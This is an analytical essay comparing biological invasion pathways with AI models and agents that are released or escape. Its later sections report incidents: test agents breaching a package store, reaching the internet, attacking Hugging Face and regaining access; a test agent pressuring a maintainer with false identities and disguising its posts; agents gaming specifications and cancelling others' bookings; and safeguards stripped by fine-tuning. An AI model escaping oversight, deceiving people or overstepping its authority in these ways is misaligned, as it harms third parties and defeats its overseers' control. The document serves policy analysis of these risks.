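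### Which arrivals succeed

Comparing all released species with all escaped ones partly means comparing mammals with plants. Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl (2011), in *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success*, avoided this problem by looking only at plants in one country. They assigned each of 1,007 alien species that reached the Czech Republic after 1500 to one or more of four pathways and recorded what stage of invasion it had reached. Some species grow outside cultivation but die out without new introductions, while others are established. Some of the established species also spread widely, and Pyšek and colleagues call these invasive whether or not they do damage, a looser definition than the one in the IPBES assessment.

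| Pathway | Species | Established (including invasive) | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 93 | 45.1% | 20.4% (19 species) |
| Escape | 599 | 25.9% | 7.7% (46 species) |
| Contaminant | 443 | 17.2% | 5.2% (23 species) |
| Stowaway | 254 | 19.7% | 5.1% (13 species) |

In the Czech Republic, a released plant species was more than two and a half times as likely as an escaped one to become invasive. Nineteen released species became invasive, compared with the 7 or so expected if the pathway made no difference. The pattern also held when Pyšek and colleagues allowed for whether a species had arrived before or after 1900. But more than six times as many species escaped as were released, so escape produced more invasive species in total. Reducing the number of invasive plants would therefore have had to start with gardens, even though each garden species was less likely to become invasive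 than a released one.

The figure for releases probably overstates the effect of the route. Foresters and landscapers plant trees and shrubs, and people had released 41.5% of the woody species in the data but only 4.2% of the others. Many of the released species were also garden plants that people later planted in the wild, presumably after seeing that they grew well. Releases may therefore succeed partly because people pick good candidates.

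Once a species had become invasive, its pathway made little difference to how far it spread. Pyšek and colleagues divided the country into 679 rectangles of about 12 by 11 kilometres, and invasive species from all four pathways occupied similar numbers of them. Contaminants did, however, grow in more types of seminatural habitat. Among newly arrived invasive species, the study estimated an average of 4.4 types for contaminants and 2.9 for the others, probably because traders distribute contaminated goods all over the country and the seeds reach many places.

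### Propagule pressure

The usual explanation for the success of releases is propagule pressure, which combines the number of individuals in each introduction with the number of introductions. Some birds are more likely to survive a hard winter if a hundred are released together than if only two are, and if they all die, the weather may be better for a second release.

People who release a species on purpose tend to release many individuals and to do so repeatedly, which ecologists call high propagule pressure. Much of the evidence on its effects still comes from the records of nineteenth-century acclimatisation societies, which tried to establish foreign animals in new countries and released birds in New Zealand and elsewhere. People who plant a species also choose sites where they expect it to grow. Repeated introductions can even sustain a population that does not breed. Haubrock and colleagues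 note that rainbow trout persist this way in some waters because new fish keep arriving.

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of propagule pressure and found a positive average effect on establishment in every subset they examined. From 11 experiments with raw data, they estimated that introducing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. If ten founders had a 25% chance of establishing (odds of one to three), a hundred would have a 79% chance (odds of about 3.7 to one) and a thousand would have a 98% chance. They conclude that biosecurity has to reduce the number of individuals introduced to single figures before establishment becomes unlikely.

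*Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (2019) covers 227 releases of two to ten birds and finds no relationship between the number of birds and success. Pairs established themselves in 18 of 67 cases and groups of ten in 4 of 17, and 28% of all the releases succeeded. This doesn't contradict the steep rise in success between 10 and 100 birds, but it makes very small releases look less safe. However, these releases were deliberate, and two birds released in a promising place probably have better prospects than two that escape from an aviary in a city.

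Escapes usually involve one or two individuals at a time. People keep so many parrots that the small risk of each one escaping adds up, as small risks do across the many users of a published model. The total number of escaped birds can match a large release without forming a flock, because the birds escape in different towns and years. This would help explain why more plant and fish species are counted under escape than under any other pathway, even though a typical escaped species has a lower success rate than a released one.

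Unintentional introductions can also involve large numbers. Crop seed may contain weed seeds at extremely high densities, which the farmer then sows into prepared soil. Pyšek and colleagues cite a study of Antarctica in which passengers' luggage and cargo carried more than 1,400 seeds of 99 kinds of plant each field season, and 30–50% of these entered the environment.

The range of 10 to 100 individuals does not carry over to AI agents, because a lone agent that can copy itself doesn't need a mate the way a lone bird does. The rest of the explanation transfers better. Someone who releases agents on purpose can launch many, replace those that fail and pay the agents' bills until they can support themselves. A developer whose agent escapes from a test won't do this.

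### Costs by pathway

The ranking changes when it is based on cost. Turbelin, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction pathways of economically costly invasive alien species*, used a global database of what invasive species cost between 1970 and 2020. They excluded forecasts, poorly documented estimates and costs not tied to a single species. They could identify a pathway for 478 of the remaining 606 species. Species that people had introduced unintentionally cost $207 billion, and those introduced intentionally cost $48 billion.

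Turbelin and colleagues count both releases and escapes as intentional, so their comparison is weaker evidence for concentrating on accidents than it appears. The escaped farm mink falls in their lower-cost intentional group, and by the same logic an agent that gets out of a test would also count as intentional. The higher-cost group consists almost entirely of contaminants and stowaways.

Insects also account for 68% of the unintentional total, while domestic cats, wild boar and rabbits make up 57% of the cost of releases. The difference between the totals may therefore reflect the species involved, such as termites and cats, more than the routes they took. The difference per species is also less striking. Unintentional species clearly cost more to manage on average, but the difference in damage costs was weaker, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in fifteen.

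Turbelin and colleagues suggest that unintentional arrivals may spread for longer before anyone notices them. They also cite a 2012 study by Pluess and colleagues, which found that campaigns to eradicate plants succeeded more often if the plants had escaped from cultivation than if they had arrived by accident in seminatural places. A keeper knows what has escaped and roughly where, and the developer of an escaped agent might have the same advantage. But low recorded costs can also mean that people didn't want to act. The public objected strongly when authorities in Britain and Italy proposed to control grey squirrels, which harm native red squirrels.

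Pathways also rank differently by monetary cost than by ecological harm. Turbelin and colleagues discuss a 2017 study by Pergl and colleagues, which found that plants that arrived by release, along corridors or unaided were more likely to have an ecological impact than those that arrived as contaminants. Turbelin and colleagues warn against spending less on the pathways with lower recorded costs.

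### Gaps in the records

All these comparisons rely on pathway databases that contain some guesswork. When Turbelin and colleagues had nothing better, they accepted indirect evidence, such as individuals growing near a botanic garden or the routes similar species had taken. This is reasonable but somewhat circular. If an assessor classifies a beetle as a contaminant because beetles usually are, that record then counts as evidence that beetles travel as contaminants. To check how the 128 species without a pathway might change the results, Turbelin and colleagues assigned them pathways at random 200 times, weighted by the kind of organism. Contaminants and stowaways remained the most expensive.

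Failed introductions are harder to record. Essl and colleagues warn that studies of established species alone give a biased picture. The Czech list is better than most because it includes species that grew outside cultivation without becoming established, but it still can't include a seed that fell out of a lorry and never sprouted. If botanists miss failed stowaways more often than failed plantings, the true success rate of stowaways is even lower than in the table. The list also leaves out plants that never spread beyond gardens, so the 7.7% for escapes is the share of escaped species that became invasive, not the risk from growing a foreign plant. The equivalent figure for AI would not measure how often agents escape.

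Experts don't always distinguish release from escape in the same way. In *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, Canavan, Avery and colleagues classify lantana and Japanese knotweed as releases because people imported them as ornamental plants, but the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose categories they follow, puts horticulture under escape. Pyšek and colleagues note a similar overlap in their data, where many released plants are formally a subgroup of the escaped ones. If the boundary is this unstable for plants, small differences between the two categories don't mean much.

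The first route also matters much less once a species has arrived. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in ballast water in the 1980s, then spread between lakes on the hulls and trailers of pleasure boats, which ballast water rules don't cover. Later they turned up in American pet shops, inside balls of algae that Ukrainian suppliers had shipped for aquariums. Canavan and colleagues find that governments document and regulate first arrivals much better than this later spread.

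### The case for common rules

Hulme and colleagues judged that releases, escapes and contaminants pose similar levels of risk, and that all three would benefit from standardised legislation. Later Czech figures don't quite support the judgement of similar risk, since a released plant was about four times as likely as a contaminant to become invasive. The species that did become invasive fit it better, because they spread about equally far whatever their route. Pyšek and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that managers should take unintentional arrivals as seriously as those from horticulture.

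Common standards also make practical sense, because an organism's later behaviour doesn't depend on the purpose its importer declared. A fish bought for a garden pond can found the same population as one bought to stock a lake. If the state closely examined only fish meant for lakes, importers would have a reason to declare that all their fish were for ponds. Similarly, a law that was strict about agents launched to run by themselves and lenient about agents meant to stay under control would give people a reason to claim that their agents were the second kind.

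Common standards can still hold different people responsible for different pathways. Hulme and colleagues suggested making the applicant responsible for a release, the importer for an escape, the exporter for a contaminant and the carrier for a stowaway. In 2015, Hulme still treated the six pathways as separate management problems, while calling for "polluter pays" legislation for introductions generally. On this approach, the route helps decide who has to act, but it is a poor reason to examine one dangerous species less carefully than another.

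## What has followed when models and agents were released on purpose

AI has a much shorter record of deliberate releases than biology. Developers have published the weights of millions of models, but far fewer people have launched an agent meant to run without an operator.

### The scale of open-weight publication

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Most of them are hardly used. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which covers the summer edition, reports that 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

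Download totals are also a poor guide to how many stray agents there could be. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A model with under a billion parameters could hardly keep itself funded and hidden. Automated systems also download the same file repeatedly, so a new download doesn't always mean that someone new has a copy.

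Even so, 1% is a lot of copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which then had over 3 million downloads a month, as an example of a model that its developer can't recall. Soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its agentic model GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed 410,100 downloads.

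People also publish derivatives, which are models made by training, compressing or converting someone else's. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate the total would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, which matches the figure 凤凰网 gives. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts models that are not on Hugging Face. Many derivatives add no new ability, but a compressed version can let people run a large model on cheaper hardware.

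### Who publishes agentic models, and how good they are

Most of the leading publishers of open models are Chinese. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. By late 2026 the best-known agentic models with published weights included Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Western companies are publishing more again, including Paris-based Mistral, with Large 4, and Amazon, which published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. According to 华尔街见闻, though, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

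These models can do agentic work. In DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same agent framework, GLM-5.3 and the earlier Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 cost $13.41. The gap was far wider in a test of scientific work, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored below 10%.

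*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on an index that keeps the same scale over time and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cybersecurity skills.

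| Measure | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Combined leaderboard, autumn 2026 | Leading open models | 2 to 5 months | 凤凰网 |
| Length of task | Best open models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

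The cybersecurity figure is the most relevant to agents that might break out or hide, and it is also the one people dispute. In a report of 20 November 2026, written with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that nobody can now assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in this field. An American developer had reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry averages over many skills, whereas the committee relies on a comparison of one, so both can be right. Their estimates differ by only a month or two. On either estimate, if a closed model turns out to be able to survive by itself, the world probably has months, not years, before anyone can download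 something similar. It may have slightly longer than the table suggests, since labs can have stronger models that they haven't released.

### Who runs the published models

The House committees examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These American companies had used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees found that such models attract companies because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems.

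Airbnb's assistant, a customised Qwen model, handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The assistant runs on American providers' servers. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

The committees worry about dependence on China and compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. They have little reason to discuss stray agents, but their evidence fits the garden trade. Airbnb's assistant is like a plant in a tended garden, because either Airbnb or its provider could switch it off without asking Alibaba. The companies using Alibaba's models in this way aren't its customers, so it has no contract through which it could learn what they do. The House Homeland Security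 Committee adds that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. A regulator trying to find every agent built on one dangerous model would have trouble after the first time this happened.

Many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, as they would a closed model, instead of downloading them. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different hosts, had open weights. A host can refuse to serve an agent that looks uncontrolled, so publishing a model's weights doesn't always remove that safeguard, but it does weaken it. Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open model without the developer approval that a closed model requires, and an agent that loses one host can try another.

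### Why publication can't be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't withdraw because people already have copies of the weights.

Publication also gives users control of the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish these with the weights, but users can choose not to run them. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Users can change these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. If the examples show it complying with harmful requests, it soon complies with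 other harmful requests too, and it keeps the rest of its abilities.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues measured this in a 2023 study that Casper and colleagues cite. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on other harmful requests. The share of requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 80%. When they instead trained the original model on ordinary, harmless instructions, the share still rose to about 16%. A business that adapts a model for its own customers may therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

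Newer models cost more to alter, but not much more. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to pay this, because somebody else has already done the work. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

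A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that users have nothing to unlock. This has substantially reduced what some models know about biological weapons, and one team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering works better on whole fields of knowledge than on tendencies such as refusal. It also looks unpromising against stray agents. They would mostly need the skills of an ordinary system administrator, such as renting a server, installing software and paying a bill, and a model without those skills would be of little use as an agent.

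Refusals are a limited defence against losing control of an agent. They may stop a model from following an instruction to spread itself, but an agent whose owner has forgotten it can keep running without receiving any harmful request. Removing refusals mostly helps people who want to launch an uncontrolled agent deliberately.

### Abilities that grow after publication

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists five trends that would make it harder to govern AI by watching large data centres: the augmentation of existing models, small models, hidden models, decentralised computing and open weights.

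A clear example of augmentation came a few months later. Alibaba published the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, when long step-by-step reasoning was still new and the leading developer kept its methods secret. Early in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained that model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 high-end processors. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%, and to about 57% when they also made it think for longer before answering. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are rough, but the gain is far too large to be noise, and tests of the model in September would have underestimated what it could be trained to do.

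Better agent files and tools can have a similar effect without any training. Running costs fall too. Mozilla calculates that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, halving roughly every eight months. Much of that drop comes from newer, smaller models, so the cost of running any particular set of weights falls more slowly.

An old model can only be improved so far, and most users move on to newer ones. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has to judge beforehand what the model will be able to do with next year's tools, while one that keeps them private can wait and see. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model as an attacker would before deciding whether to publish, and that they offer partial access first to discover unexpected uses while the weights are still private. Both steps are sensible, though neither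 would have revealed a training method that nobody had yet made public.

### Agents launched to run without an operator

The first widely known attempt was partly a joke. In April 2023 an anonymous person set up ChaosGPT using Auto-GPT, a free program that used OpenAI's models to work through tasks step by step. The person gave it goals that included destroying humanity and let it act without asking permission before each step. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about a Soviet hydrogen bomb on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended its account within weeks. ChaosGPT ran on its creator's computer with rented access to OpenAI's models. Either the creator or OpenAI could have stopped it at any time, so it was not truly released.

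Truth Terminal lasted much longer. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it in 2024 on a version of Meta's Llama and gave it an account on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its holdings later rose to more than a million dollars on paper during a craze for a cryptocurrency it had promoted. It is better described as captive than as living in the wild, because Ayrey vetted its posts and looked after its wallet, and much of its income came from people who found the experiment entertaining.

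More recent projects, such as Spore.fun, are designed to run without an operator. The start-up Conway Research goes further in promoting Automaton, a program it put online in February 2026, as AI that earns its own existence and replicates without a human. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own computing power and stops when the money runs out. A person can set up such an agent in an afternoon, but the design isn't evidence that any of them has supported itself, because an agent with enough starting money will look self-sufficient for weeks.

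A fair test would count only what strangers paid for an agent's work, not starting money, donations or token purchases. It would run long enough for the agent to face a few ordinary setbacks, such as a suspended account or a rise in prices. The people who launched the agent would have to leave it alone, which those with a reputation or a token to protect are least likely to do. Well-documented results of this kind are scarce, so the known launches are better evidence of what people are willing to try than of what agents can survive.

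Releasing an agent on purpose does not require open weights. ChaosGPT ran on a rented model, and of these cases only Truth Terminal depended on weights that Meta had published. For now, the scarce resource seems to be money, or someone willing to supply it. Open weights would matter more for an agent that could already cover its own costs, because no model developer could then cut off its access to the model.

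### The case for openness

Publication lets people study a model without its developer's permission. Qi and colleagues could retrain Llama 2 on their own machines because Meta had published it, and Casper and colleagues say DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of the three main machine learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Without published weights, most of what outsiders know about how models fail would have to come from the companies that sell them.

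Mozilla gives examples from outside the technology industry. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis on a phone without a signal. These are good arguments for openness, but they concern small or specialised models that pose almost no risk of becoming uncontrolled agents, so they don't settle whether a company should publish a trillion-parameter model that can work alone for hours.

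For large models, the better arguments for publishing the weights concern competition and power. A company that rents a closed model has to accept its supplier's prices and rules, while one with a copy of the weights can keep using them whatever the publisher decides later. Much of the value of publication therefore comes from its being irreversible, which is also the main objection to it. Publication shifts power only partly, since few organisations can train such a model and running one well still takes expensive hardware. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production less often, and developers most often named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle.

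Defenders can need open models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and that the providers' guardrails blocked them because the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and any leaked passwords inside the company.

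OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. Such programmes could meet much of defenders' need without the models being published, but a victim has to have joined before the attack and still has to send the evidence to an outside company. In the July incident, the defender went without the better models and used one that anybody could download, which complicates the common reassurance that the time lag will give defenders better models than attackers for a few months.

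### Whether stray agents have come from published weights

Nobody appears to have traced a self-sustaining population of uncontrolled agents to published weights. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that no system had yet fully demonstrated the abilities to escape and accumulate resources, so such a population is unlikely to have existed before then.

Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that the attacker used an open-source AI tool for testing security, running on a DeepSeek model. If that tool worked as an agent, it was uncontrolled in the sense that nobody accountable could direct it. But DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and as a hosted service, so the attacker may have used the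 hosted service rather than published weights. Agents used in an attack like this would be comparable to an established species only if they kept operating after the attacker had lost interest.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker's agents ran on a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI then investigated and found that its own models were responsible. If the agents had run on downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check. The agents also might not have stood out. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网, presumably mostly on somebody's instructions. Incidents involving closed models are therefore more likely to be traced to those responsible,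 and a list of known cases will overstate the labs' share of the problem.

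## Reported cases of AI agents and models getting out unintentionally

Most of the well-documented cases of agents acting in places where nobody intended them to act are from safety tests in 2026. In those tests, mainly actions and data got out, and the operators could stop the agents once they noticed. In other, older cases, people let a model's weights out and nobody could get them back.

| Case | What was supposed to hold it | What got out | Closest pathway category |
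|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Test environments without internet access | Actions, data, and footholds on outside machines | Escape, but only partial |
| Four tests of Anthropic's models | A test environment that was meant to be offline | Actions on the open internet | Escape through a keeper's mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | The limits of the task | Actions against real people and a real software project | None |
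| Australian gym-booking agent, August 2026 | The user's wishes and the gym's booking rules | Unauthorised changes to bookings | None |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | An application form and a licence | Weights | None, until someone loses or frees an agent |

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that could reach the internet.

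According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began in earnest during training on 8 May, two months before the break-in. An agent's spreadsheet task depended on online files that it couldn't open, so it tried to make the package store fetch them. This failed, but it left a file in the store. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, and a month later they had administrator rights over it.

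OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. Responders then found that agents had taken over the store. The responders rebuilt it and closed the hole they knew about, but the people in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

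OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some of these signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have", which seems fairer because the June responders had already found both the message board and the test behind it.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack developed after one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others on 10 July. The next day,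 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level control in several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, along with passwords and some private data. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to Quartz (2026). The Record reported that Hugging Face's early findings included no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Many people download models from the site, so a tampered-with model would have kept spreading as a contaminant long after the agents had gone.

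The agents attacked Hugging Face to help them pass tasks in ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the secret strings by cheating. They wanted information from Hugging Face about the automated scorer, which they expected to reject any string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. None of this suggests that the agents were trying to establish themselves outside OpenAI, which supports the earlier point that an agent can leave without wanting to be free.

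The attack subsided when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents continued operating inside OpenAI's research network, where they gained control of a cluster on 19 July and set off an alert. In a separate run that day, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this episode. It suggests that cleaning up after an escape will be harder, since stopping the agents doesn't remove what they have left for later ones. OpenAI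 connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it found credentials in their files that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. It went public the next day.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in light use. Even with full access to its own computers, OpenAI took ten days to find everything that was running. It has since tightened its isolation and monitoring, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

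### Whether any weights left OpenAI

OpenAI's two accounts describe no weights leaving the company, and the technical report is fairly specific about other things that left, including a package store key that agents copied to an outside site. But OpenAI doesn't expressly rule out a loss of weights, and Wijk and colleagues can't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. The period after 13 July is the least certain, because agents then controlled a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these would have given access to weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, but a careful company would do this whether or not weights had been taken.

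Indirect evidence suggests that the agents did not copy the model weights to outside hardware. Activity on the message board fell sharply when OpenAI's runs ended, whereas a copy running elsewhere would have kept going. The agents' known aims also gave them little reason to take the weights. This isn't proof, because a copy that nobody has started yet would leave no such trace, but most likely every agent in the attack did its reasoning on OpenAI's machines throughout.

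That makes the incident a partial escape, in which the agents mostly stayed where they were kept but reached outside, like an octopus taking fish from the next tank. It fits the escape category because it was unintended and a barrier failed. The package store also served as a corridor, because OpenAI had built it for another purpose and it linked agents that would otherwise have stayed apart.

It is harder to say whether the agents were uncontrolled. OpenAI could have ended the tests on any day between 8 and 19 July, and ending them worked when it finally did so. But OpenAI didn't know it had a reason to end them, so it is doubtful that anyone could "reliably" shut the agents down during those twelve days. The agents did not form a self-sustaining population, since they depended on OpenAI for every step of their reasoning.

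### Tests in which the internet was open

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude got out of a test environment without having to break through any barrier. An outside partner had built the cybersecurity tests, and Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the open internet. Biologists would still call this an escape, as they would if an animal left a farm through a gate that a farmhand had left open, but it is poor evidence of how well an agent can defeat containment. It also makes blame harder to assign, because an agent that attacks a real computer while its instructions describe a simulation is in a different position from one that has just broken out of containment.

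The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters turned off so that it could measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

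A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them.

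AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no harm from the behaviour, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI rightly says that this was not a sandbox escape, because the agents went only where AISI had let them go and AISI could still switch them off. But nobody had instructed them to leave real people alone, because nobody had thought it necessary with earlier models. The problem was still serious, and the agent involved arguably behaved worse towards people than OpenAI's agents did. None of the six pathways covers such a case, so a rule that applied only to escapes would miss it.

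AISI found that a mistake in some of its prompts made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed. AISI also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. Its analysis had produced mixed results when it published the report, so confusion about what was real may be part of the explanation.

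### The gym-booking agent

The Australian case happened in ordinary use, not in a test. A man ABC News called Andrew had set up OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on its user's behalf, to book his gym classes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent replied that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this on the person in first place.

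Andrew learned of this from the agent. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it couldn't. Information Age reports that the agent explained why the booking system allowed it to remove the customer but not to return them. Information Age also reports that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which is a reason to want confirmation from the gym before relying heavily on the details.

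The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, treats the case as "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves what someone asked for in a way they didn't want. That seems right. Andrew could have closed the program at any moment, so the agent was neither loose nor uncontrolled. The case belongs with that of the Amazon coding agent that deleted a production environment, since both agents exceeded their authority while their operators knew exactly where the agents were.

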